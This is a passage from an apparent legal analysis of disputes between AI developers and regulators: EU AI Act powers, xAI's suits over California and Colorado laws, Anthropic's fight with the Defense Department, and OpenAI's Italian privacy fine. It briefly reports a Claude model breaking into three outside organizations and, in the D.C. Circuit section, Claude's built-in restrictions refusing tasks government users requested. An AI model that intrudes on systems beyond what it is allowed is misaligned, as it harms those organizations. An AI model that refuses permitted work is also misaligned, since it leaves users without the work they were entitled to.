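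Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce its interpretation of the Act. Article 91 lets it request documents and information. Article 92 lets it test a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. For these tests, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to ask for source code, the model's internal parameters, and the same access as the company's own staff. It can also require the developer to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests.

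These powers matter for disputes about facts. In California, the February argument over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on tests for long-range autonomy that only OpenAI could run in full. The Commission could run its own tests, but may not have enough specialists to do so often. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small, and cites a report recommending at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

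Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Before making one, it can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. The dispute then ends without a ruling on what the Act required, which leaves the question open for other developers.

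Outsiders can prompt the Commission to act, though most cannot force it to. A company that builds on someone else's model can file a complaint about the developer. A panel of 60 independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert, and the Office must then decide within two weeks whether to use its powers. The Act gives members of the public the right to complain to national authorities, which can ask the Commission to intervene. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, thinks this right may extend to complaints about general-purpose models, but no authority has confirmed that. If the right does extend that far, a group like the Midas Project could make a formal complaint in Europe that it cannot make under SB 53.

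### The first requests for information

The Commission began using Article 91 within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, dates the first letters to 24 August 2026. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, which it did not name, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

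Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that more than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. The Commission sent safety questions, covering security, outside testing, and monitoring after release, only to some developers of the "most advanced" models. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every developer because it had already been in close contact with some of them.

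In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had written to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office wrote about the Hugging Face attack and a Claude model that broke into three outside organizations. The AI Office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagreed over whether the Act applied to the incidents.

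The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv explains that the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a second one, after which the company risks a fine for not responding. The Commission can also fine a company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A developer that believes the Act does not cover an internal model could answer questions about it while stating its objection, which would preserve the argument without provoking a second dispute over a refusal to answer.

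The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if those fail. These private discussions can settle an ambiguity within weeks, but other developers do not learn the answer, and no court reviews it. The Commission has been firmer in public. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that after the summer's incidents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases".

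### Fines and the right to be heard

The maximum fine is 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the rule reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 101*. Developers can be fined for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models, withholding information, denying access to a model or ignoring a request under Article 93. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3 percent at more than €9 billion. California's maximum is much lower, at $1 million per violation.

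Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can see the documents that the findings cite, with other companies' secrets removed. Only its outside lawyers and experts can see the rest of the file in full, and they may not share it with the developer. Nobody outside the Commission is entitled to see its internal correspondence, so a developer may never learn whether the AI Office's staff disagreed about what a rule meant. The Commission generally has five years to impose a fine, but each formal step, including a request for information, restarts that period, up to ten years in total.

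To fine a developer, the Commission must show that it acted "intentionally or negligently". A developer might argue that it honestly misread an unclear rule, but EU judges have interpreted that defense narrowly in competition law. In *Schenker* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a company could not escape a fine for price-fixing merely because its lawyers had advised that its conduct was legal. A developer that relied on the Commission's own guidelines would have a much stronger defense.

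A developer can challenge a fine in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges do not have to defer to the Commission on the amount, and can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Increases are rare, but in 2007 the General Court slightly raised a fine on the chemicals company BASF. The Commission usually lets a company provide a bank guarantee instead of paying while the case continues.

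### How EU judges review the Commission

EU courts decide for themselves what a law means, as American judges have done since *Loper Bright* ended Chevron deference. They defer more to the Commission on complex economic or technical assessments, where they check that the facts are accurate and the reasoning coherent, and intervene if the Commission has made a manifest error.

No court has yet reviewed a Commission decision on a general-purpose model. The closest precedent is a dispute over the Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on companies it classes as "gatekeepers". Like the AI Act, it sets numerical thresholds that create a presumption, which a company can argue against. In September 2023 the Commission designated ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, as a gatekeeper. TikTok had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ByteDance was worth more than €75 billion.

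ByteDance accepted that it met the thresholds but argued that they were misleading. It said that most of its value came from its business in China and that in Europe TikTok was a challenger to established companies such as Meta. ByteDance sued in November 2023 and asked the court to suspend the designation until the case was decided, arguing that complying would risk exposing confidential information about how TikTok profiles its users. The court's president refused in February 2024 because ByteDance had not shown that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm. The gatekeeper duties took effect in March.

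The General Court ruled against ByteDance in July 2024. The judges agreed with the Commission about the standard of proof and also examined ByteDance's evidence in some detail. They found that the company's worldwide value reflected its financial capacity to make money from its European users, and that TikTok had quickly grown to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram in the EU. ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice.

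The case took only eight months because the court used a faster procedure than usual, but ByteDance still had to comply for four months before it learned whether the Commission was right. A developer contesting the systemic-risk label would probably also have to comply while it waited for a ruling, and the wait could be much longer under the ordinary procedure. The developer would have one argument that ByteDance lacked, though, because the Digital Markets Act uses the word "manifestly" and the AI Act does not.

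The Commission sometimes loses in court, particularly when it uses the wrong procedure to make a rule. In September 2025 the General Court annulled its decisions on the fees that Meta and TikTok owed under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The Commission had used those individual decisions to set out its method for counting users, when the law required it to adopt a general legal act. The court kept the fees in force for up to a year to give the Commission time to correct the problem.

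That ruling could matter if the Commission uses the strongest power in its July 2026 regulation, which lets it keep a model off the market in an urgent case after only a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act. Legislators wrote a power to order interim measures into both the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, but Article 93 of the AI Act mentions no such power. The Commission created it in a regulation that was supposed to set out procedures. A developer could argue that only legislators can grant a power that drastic. The Commission would answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, and the regulation just lets it do so sooner.

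A developer that received such an order would first have to persuade a judge to suspend it. EU courts rarely treat lost revenue as irreparable, because a company can seek compensation later. Unless the order threatened the company's survival or would permanently damage its market position, the model would probably stay off sale in Europe until the court had ruled on the order itself.

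## Developers that sue first: xAI and Anthropic

A developer that disputes a rule can sue the government before a regulator accuses it of a violation, and ask a judge to strike the rule down, as the American laboratories did with the FDA's rule on medical tests. xAI did this with a California law on training data and then with a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. Anthropic sued the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, after the department labeled it a "supply chain risk". Developers usually sue early to seek an order that spares them from complying while the case runs.

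### The "high-level summary"

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. xAI sued the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, in federal court three days before the law took effect, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*.

The summary must cover the data's general sources, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. The duty reaches back to models released since 2022. As Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, the statute does not specify how detailed a "high-level summary" must be, and the Attorney General had issued no guidance by January. The act has no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through the general unfair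 competition law that Bonta later used against OpenAI.

xAI made three arguments. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government cannot take private property without paying for it, and trade secrets can count as property. xAI argued that its choice of datasets gives it an advantage over competitors only while it stays secret. It called the act "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", a phrase that Simpson quotes in *xAI v. Bonta*. Because the act covers models that developers released before it existed, xAI could also say that it had reason to expect secrecy when it built them.

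xAI's second argument was that the state was forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. Courts usually allow governments to require "purely factual" and uncontroversial disclosures about a product. xAI wanted the courts to limit that rule to advertising or to disclosures that prevent consumer deception. It also suggested that legislators were partly motivated by concerns about bias in AI, a controversial subject. Sokhansanj points out that the statute does not require developers to report on bias. Narrowing the rule as xAI wants would put many other disclosure laws at risk, including SB 53.

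xAI's third argument, under the Fourteenth Amendment, was that the act is too vague for a company to know what it requires. This fits awkwardly with its first argument, that the act destroys trade secrets. The trade secrets argument depends on reading "high-level summary" as demanding a good deal of detail, whereas the vagueness argument depends on the phrase having no clear meaning. Lawyers may argue both in the alternative, but a judge who thinks the phrase plainly means a few general paragraphs will probably reject both.

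Suing first reverses the usual incentives. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI argued that its framework required less than its critics claimed. A company challenging a law has a stronger case if the law is demanding, so the state has reason to read it modestly. California had published no interpretation before xAI sued, but its best answer to the trade-secret claim was that "high-level" means general. Open Markets Institute (2026), which joined a brief supporting the state, defends the act as a requirement to disclose basic facts.

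OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries instead. Both were fairly general, especially OpenAI's. If the Attorney General accepts them as sufficient, xAI would have to explain why a similar summary would reveal its secrets. Posting a short summary was also an easy way for both companies to act on their own interpretation first, since the state could object later. But neither company has an official answer, and a later Attorney General could decide that their summaries are not detailed enough.

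Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the act on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, xAI had to show that the information it would have to disclose qualified as trade secrets, and Bernal found its claim too abstract. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and the appeal was still pending in late July.

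xAI has some reason for hope there. U.S. Chamber of Commerce records that in 2024 the same appeals court reversed a similar refusal in a case brought by X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company. That case concerned a California law under which platforms had to report on how they moderate content. Describing one's policy on hate speech involves more opinion than stating the size of a dataset, though, so the precedent helps xAI less than it might seem. Even a win would not give xAI a final reading of the phrase, because California's own courts have the last word on what a California statute means.

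### Suing before anyone has enforced the law

Federal courts decide only real disputes, so a company that sues before the state has acted must normally show that it intends to do something the law arguably forbids and faces a credible threat of enforcement. California had declined to promise not to take action against xAI, and Bernal treated that as enough of a threat, PPC Land reports.

The state could have tried to end the case by promising not to sue xAI over a summary as general as OpenAI's, but that would have committed the Attorney General to a lenient reading of the act, at least for the time being. A lawsuit can therefore pressure an enforcer to say what a rule means when companies have no formal way to ask, as with SB 53. But suing is expensive, and the state can decline to answer, as California did.

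Courts turn away suits that come too early. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged a California law on children's use of social media. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that its objection to the law's age checks was premature, because that duty would not begin until 2027 and the Attorney General had yet to write the rules for it. Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025) notes that the case also shows how hard it can be for an association to sue on its members' behalf. A developer that wants an early answer may have to sue in its own name, which exposes its practices to scrutiny.

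On 9 April 2026 xAI sued Colorado's Attorney General, Philip Weiser, to stop him enforcing the Colorado AI Act. The act, passed in 2024, required developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination. Legislators had postponed its start to 30 June 2026, so nobody could enforce it when xAI sued, but courts often hear such cases when the start date is fixed and close. Suing this early is still risky because legislators can rewrite the law before it takes effect, and a court will normally dismiss a challenge to a provision that no longer exists.

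### What a preliminary injunction settles

A preliminary injunction is an order that tells the parties what they may do until the court decides the case. The Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The company must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favors it, and that the order would serve the public interest.

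In ruling on xAI's motion, Judge Bernal predicted the lawsuit's outcome but did not decide it. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes Bernal as writing that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". xAI lost the motion because it needed to show a probability of success, but its lawsuit continues.

What xAI must do while its lawsuit is pending may matter more to it than the final ruling. Without an injunction, it has to post a summary or risk a suit from the state, in which a judge would decide how much detail was enough. If xAI publishes a real trade secret, winning later cannot make it secret again. That is a reason to grant injunctions readily in secrecy cases, but only if the company can identify the secret at stake. Judges can let it do so under seal, so that competitors do not see the secret.

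### Anthropic and "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department began over a contract, and much of it concerned who would interpret the contract's limits. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

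Under the department's wording, government lawyers would initially decide whether a use was lawful, while Anthropic's wording would give the company some say over what counted as mass surveillance. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He took this as a demand for a role in approving military operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never objected to particular operations and that the limits reflected what Claude could do reliably.

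Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. He threatened either to label it a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

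The department then made formal designations under two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Defense procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Whose interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
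| Interim ruling | Injunction for Anthropic, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September |

The government had asked the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, to disregard Hegseth's announcement because he plainly had no legal authority to impose such a ban. Courts can review only an agency's final actions, and the government argued that the announcement could not be one. Lin disagreed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), reasoning that officials could otherwise escape review by exceeding their powers. The announcement was already affecting business before the department issued any formal document, since law firms had advised contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

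### Is a difficult supplier a supply chain risk?

Under the 2010 law, a supply chain risk exists when "an adversary" might sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it, or otherwise subvert it. Michael argued in a memorandum that Anthropic met this definition because its restrictive terms gave it an "operational veto". In court, the government also said that Anthropic's hostile public statements raised the risk that the company would sabotage a future version of Claude if it did not get its way.

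Lin held that the law is aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The department's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". She thought the government's reading would let a secretary apply the label to any supplier he found too arrogant or difficult to trust.

The government replied that predicting such risks was within its expertise, so the judge should defer. *Loper Bright* ended deference to an agency's reading of a statute, but not to its predictions. Lin wrote that "even according maximum deference" she could find no basis for suspecting Anthropic of planning sabotage. Anthropic had given unrebutted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down Claude once the military had deployed it. The government had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off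 during an operation, but later relied only on the risk of a malicious update. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's AI model. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

She also ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The department had also skipped steps in its own process. Its notices to Congress did not discuss less drastic measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although the regulations assigned it to the under secretary for intelligence.

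The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk the 2018 act covers. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. Katsas found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. He also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. The majority left it to the President and the Secretary to balance the competing risks.

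The two decisions differ partly because the statutes are worded differently. The 2018 act's "any person" is broader than "an adversary", and the act also covers attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a product. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, reports that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, and he argues that the legislative history points to narrower threats. In its request for a rehearing by the full court, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says the ruling gives the Secretary power over all contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive".

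The judges also saw the facts differently. One set of refusals the government cited came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Lin saw no sign that Anthropic had intended harm and noted that it had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The military version had fewer restrictions, and she found that Anthropic could enforce its two remaining limits only by contract. The D.C. Circuit majority considered built-in restrictions that had already blocked government work to be part of the risk, whatever the motive for them.

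The department had a legitimate worry about depending on a supplier that might refuse a task at a bad moment. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. But the department could have bought from someone else, and Lin's order left it free to do so. The label goes further by keeping the company out of other contractors' defense work. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) of more uncertainty for contractors. Many software suppliers restrict how customers may use their products, so CCIA's concern is reasonable if the majority's reading stands.

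### Two interim positions at once

The two courts also issued opposite interim rulings within two weeks. Lin's injunction restored the position before the announcements of 27 February. It did not require the department to use Claude, and the department could still switch to other suppliers by lawful means. The government later argued that Anthropic needed no permanent order because its federal contracts were still in place and its valuation had risen. Lin answered that these were effects of the injunction.

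In Washington, Anthropic asked for a stay, which suspends an official decision while a court reviews it and depends on much the same test. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges called the meaning of "supply-chain risk" a novel and difficult question. They refused the stay mainly because of the balance of harms, giving more weight to the harm of having a court manage how the department obtained AI during a war than to a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company. Anthropic had told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and she had treated the breach of its constitutional rights as irreparable harm in itself.

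As a result, the injunction let Anthropic keep working with civilian agencies and with military contractors on unrelated business, but the 2018 act still kept Claude out of defense contracts. Anthropic lost in the court where the government could most directly cite the needs of an ongoing war. Karen LeCraft Henderson, one of the three judges who refused the stay, later dissented from the final decision. At the May hearing, she had said she did "not see any evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

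Neither case is over. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal Lin's decision, and the Ninth Circuit had paused an earlier appeal against her injunction to wait for the ruling in Washington. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case on 13 October, and the court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has overturned three major rulings that smaller panels made in the government's favor. The exclusion under the 2018 act stays in force in the meantime.

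## OpenAI and the Italian data protection authority

xAI and Anthropic went to court early, hoping to avoid complying while their cases ran. In Italy, OpenAI did the reverse. It changed ChatGPT within weeks to satisfy an emergency order in 2023, and sued only after a fine followed in late 2024. It won in March 2026, but the judge never decided whether the regulator had read the law correctly.

Italy's regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The GDPR took effect in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT was released, and does not mention language models. The Garante can order a company to stop using personal data and fine it up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

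### A ban and nine conditions

On 20 March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers, 440 of them in Italy. Ten days later the Garante's president ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there.

The order covered much more than the bug. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people it was using their data, had no legal basis for training its models on it, and let ChatGPT give false information about real people. It also objected that nothing kept out children under 13, OpenAI's minimum age. Wery (2023), in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, complained the next day that the decision was rushed and thinly reasoned, and that it missed the fundamental questions AI raises under the GDPR.

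OpenAI offered to cooperate and asked for the ban to end, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The Garante agreed to suspend the ban on nine conditions. OpenAI had to explain its training publicly, let people object to the use of their data, correct or erase false statements about them, and check users' ages. It also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media and agree the content with the Garante in advance. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI offered people across the EU its new form for refusing the use of their personal data in training.

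One condition concerned the meaning of the law. The Garante told OpenAI not to rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and to choose between consent and "legitimate interest" instead. OpenAI chose legitimate interest. It later said it had relied on the contract only to provide the service, so it may not have given up much.

### What legal basis training needs

Under the GDPR, a company may use personal data only if it has one of six legal bases. A commercial developer could plausibly use three of them: consent, contract and legitimate interest. Consent is hard to get from everyone named on web pages copied in bulk. A contract may cover the messages a user sends to ChatGPT, but people who have never used ChatGPT have no contract with OpenAI. These limits matter because OpenAI told the Garante that over 99 percent of its pre-training data came from public sources such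 as Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages.

To rely on legitimate interest, a developer must show that its aim is lawful, that it needs the personal data to achieve that aim, and that the rights and interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Suppose the training data includes a local news story about a shopkeeper's bankruptcy. The developer can argue, as OpenAI did, that a model cannot learn language from text stripped of all personal information. The shopkeeper can reply that nobody named in a local paper expects to help train a chatbot, and that the developer could have removed the name. The outcome may depend on safeguards, such as whether the shopkeeper knew of an easy way to object. Data on matters such as health or religion needs a further justification, which is difficult to supply for text collected in bulk.

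### The €15 million fine

The Garante adopted its fine on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December. The fine was about 1.6 percent of OpenAI's 2023 turnover.

| Breach the Garante found | Fine | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No legal basis identified before training data use began, poor privacy information, no age checks | €9 million | The GDPR did not yet apply at launch, and it does not require age checks |
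| Failure to notify the Garante of the March 2023 data breach | €320,000 | It told the Irish regulator within 72 hours and expected it to inform the others |
| Failure to run the information campaign as ordered | €5.68 million | It ran a campaign in good faith and misunderstood what the Garante wanted |

The Garante found in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen any legal basis before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, since its lawyers began documenting one in January 2023 and finished a draft in late February. The Garante left it to the Irish regulator to decide whether legitimate interest was adequate. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summarizes the main finding more broadly, as training without an adequate legal basis.

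OpenAI mainly argued that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview, and that the GDPR began to apply only once people in the EU discovered it and used it as a service. The Garante replied that whether the law applies depends on what the company offers, not on when people find it. The Garante's reading is better, but it does not settle whether the GDPR applied at launch, because a company must also intend to serve people in the EU. OpenAI said that it had not targeted Italy and that the interface was only in English. The Garante inferred intent partly from OpenAI's lawyers starting work on GDPR documents six weeks after the launch, which is weak evidence of what the company intended on launch day.

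OpenAI incurred more than a third of the fine for misjudging an interim order, an issue separate from how privacy law applies to AI. It had arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and bought space in two papers without first agreeing the content with the Garante. This part of the fine was far larger than the part for failing to report the data breach.

OpenAI could have closed the case by paying half the fine within 60 days. Instead it sued in Rome, where a judge suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. Filing the suit automatically suspended a second, six-month campaign that the Garante had ordered along with the fine.

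### Why the Rome court annulled it

On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's entire decision because the Garante no longer had the legal power (competence) to decide the case. The judge, Damiana Colla, upheld this objection, one of ten OpenAI had raised, and did not examine the rest.

The GDPR has a "one-stop-shop" for companies that process data across borders. The regulator in the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment leads, and the others cooperate with it. A company with no EU establishment has to deal with each national regulator separately. OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT. The Irish regulator recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings and almost nine months before it imposed the fine.

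Both sides relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. According to that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead regulator if the company sets up in the EU before a final decision. The Garante thought this applied only to continuing breaches, citing a passage that describes the opinion as dealing "mainly" with them. It sent those breaches to Ireland and kept the ones it considered finished. Colla answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". She added that under the Garante's approach, a court would have to analyze the nature of each breach before it knew which regulator had the power to investigate it. Other national regulators had already passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

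Christakis and Monga (2026), who criticize the ruling, argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the Irish regulator cannot act on conduct that ended before OpenAI had a presence in Ireland, because its power comes from that presence. They think nobody may now be able to punish what OpenAI did at launch, and suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may need to settle the question. In *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm instead expects the Irish regulator to deal with the alleged breaches.

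The failure to report the data breach is the hardest charge for Ireland to pursue, because the 72-hour deadline expired on 23 March 2023, the day before OpenAI incorporated its Irish company. The charge over the legal basis for training is easier, because OpenAI kept training models after February 2024 and Ireland can examine that conduct even if it cannot examine the launch period.

Christakis and Monga also warn that other developers could copy the sequence. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has no EU establishment and faces about a dozen national investigations. They say it could defeat all of them by having a subsidiary recognized before any regulator reached a decision. There is little sign that OpenAI planned its own move this way. It told the Garante that it was already setting up the Irish company when the data breach happened. But the law firm ADVANT Nctm now describes the choice of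 country and the speed of recognition as a "strategic lever for risk management".

PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) noted in June that the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court. Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case, *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026), ends with the March ruling and lists no appeal. The AI Act makes the Commission the only enforcer for general-purpose models, which avoids this kind of dispute over them.

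### One reading for every regulator

The Board tried to settle the question of training in Opinion 28/2024. After persuading Meta in June 2024 to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, the Irish regulator asked the Board for a common position. The Board adopted the opinion in December, too late to influence the fine that the Garante announced a few days later.

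The Board accepted that legitimate interest can justify training if the developer passes the three-part test. It told national regulators to consider, among other things, whether people could reasonably expect this use of their data and what safeguards the developer had adopted. It also rejected the argument that a trained model never contains personal data. A developer that calls its model anonymous must show that the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant. If the developer cannot show this, unlawful training may make later use of the model unlawful too.

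The opinion gives regulators a common test, but they may reach different answers because the Board left them to weigh the interests case by case. It does not bind companies or courts. Regulators have more reason to follow it, because if one departs from it, another regulator or the Commission can refer the matter to the Board, which can then issue a binding decision.

In the Rome case, Colla's ruling depended on a non-binding 2019 opinion, which she called "soft law" and treated as an authoritative guide. Such opinions don't always produce uniform interpretation, since OpenAI and the Garante had drawn opposite conclusions from the same text.

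### Suing the Board

Whether a company can challenge the Board directly depends on which power the Board has used. In December 2020 the Irish regulator proposed to fine WhatsApp for telling users too little about how it handled their data. Other regulators objected, and in 2021 the Board issued a binding decision that required a higher fine. Ireland then fined WhatsApp €225 million.

WhatsApp sued the Board in the EU's General Court, which dismissed the case in 2022 without considering the merits. It reasoned that the Board had addressed its decision to regulators and WhatsApp could contest the final Irish decision in an Irish court. In *WhatsApp Ireland v. European Data Protection Board* (2026), the Court of Justice held that the Board's decision did have binding effects and directly concerned WhatsApp, because it left the Irish regulator no choice on the points it settled. It sent the case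 back to the General Court.

If the Board ever settled a dispute about AI training with a binding decision, a developer could use this ruling to get an interpretation from EU judges without first persuading a national court to refer the question. The ruling does not help a developer that objects to Opinion 28/2024, because that opinion, like the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, is not binding. In 2025 the General Court rejected Meta's challenge to a different Board opinion, on making users choose between paying and accepting tracking, because that opinion was not binding either.

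### What the early orders settled

The Garante's emergency order led OpenAI to change its practices within a month. In 2023 OpenAI adopted the privacy notice, the training opt-out and the age checks, while denying that the GDPR required age checks. The fine took 19 months to arrive, and the Rome judgment annulled the fine 16 months later but not the emergency order. As the Cross-Border Data Forum points out, OpenAI made the 2023 changes because a regulator forced it to act, not because of a fine.

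Ireland's regulator has had similar results. Meta resumed training in May 2025 after a pause of almost a year, with clearer notices, an easier way to object and more filtering of personal data. X permanently stopped using some of its European users' posts to train the Grok chatbot after the regulator went to the Irish High Court in August 2024. No court made a final ruling in either case on whether the training was lawful. The closest was an appeals court in Cologne, which refused in May 2025 to stop Meta's training and accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis, but only in a fast-track proceeding.

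Early orders work because a developer loses users every day it is offline, while a court may take years to rule. That pressure is just as strong when the regulator is wrong, so the speed that Wery criticized is a real drawback. A company that complies instead of litigating also leaves no precedent for its competitors. The pressure fails against a developer that is willing to stay out of the market. The Garante also banned DeepSeek, and that ban was still in place in March 2026.

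The Rome ruling limits regulators' power to fine more than their power to impose urgent measures. The GDPR lets a national regulator impose such measures for up to three months even when another country's regulator is in charge, and Colla listed this among the exceptions to the one-stop-shop. The Garante can also still fine foreign developers that have no EU establishment. In July 2026 it fined the American company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, €158,000 for breaches that included poor privacy information and weak protection of minors, the news agency Radiocor reported.

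Legislators may decide before the courts do whether legitimate interest is a valid basis for developing AI. The Commission has proposed amending the GDPR to recognize it as one, which would largely confirm the choice OpenAI made under pressure in April 2023.

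## Canada's Privacy Commissioner, a regulator that cannot give orders

Five days after the Garante's emergency ban on OpenAI in Italy, Canada's Privacy Commissioner announced an investigation of the company. The Commissioner could not have imposed a similar ban. Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), lets the Commissioner investigate a company, compel evidence, publish findings and recommend changes, but not order those changes or fine a company that rejects them.

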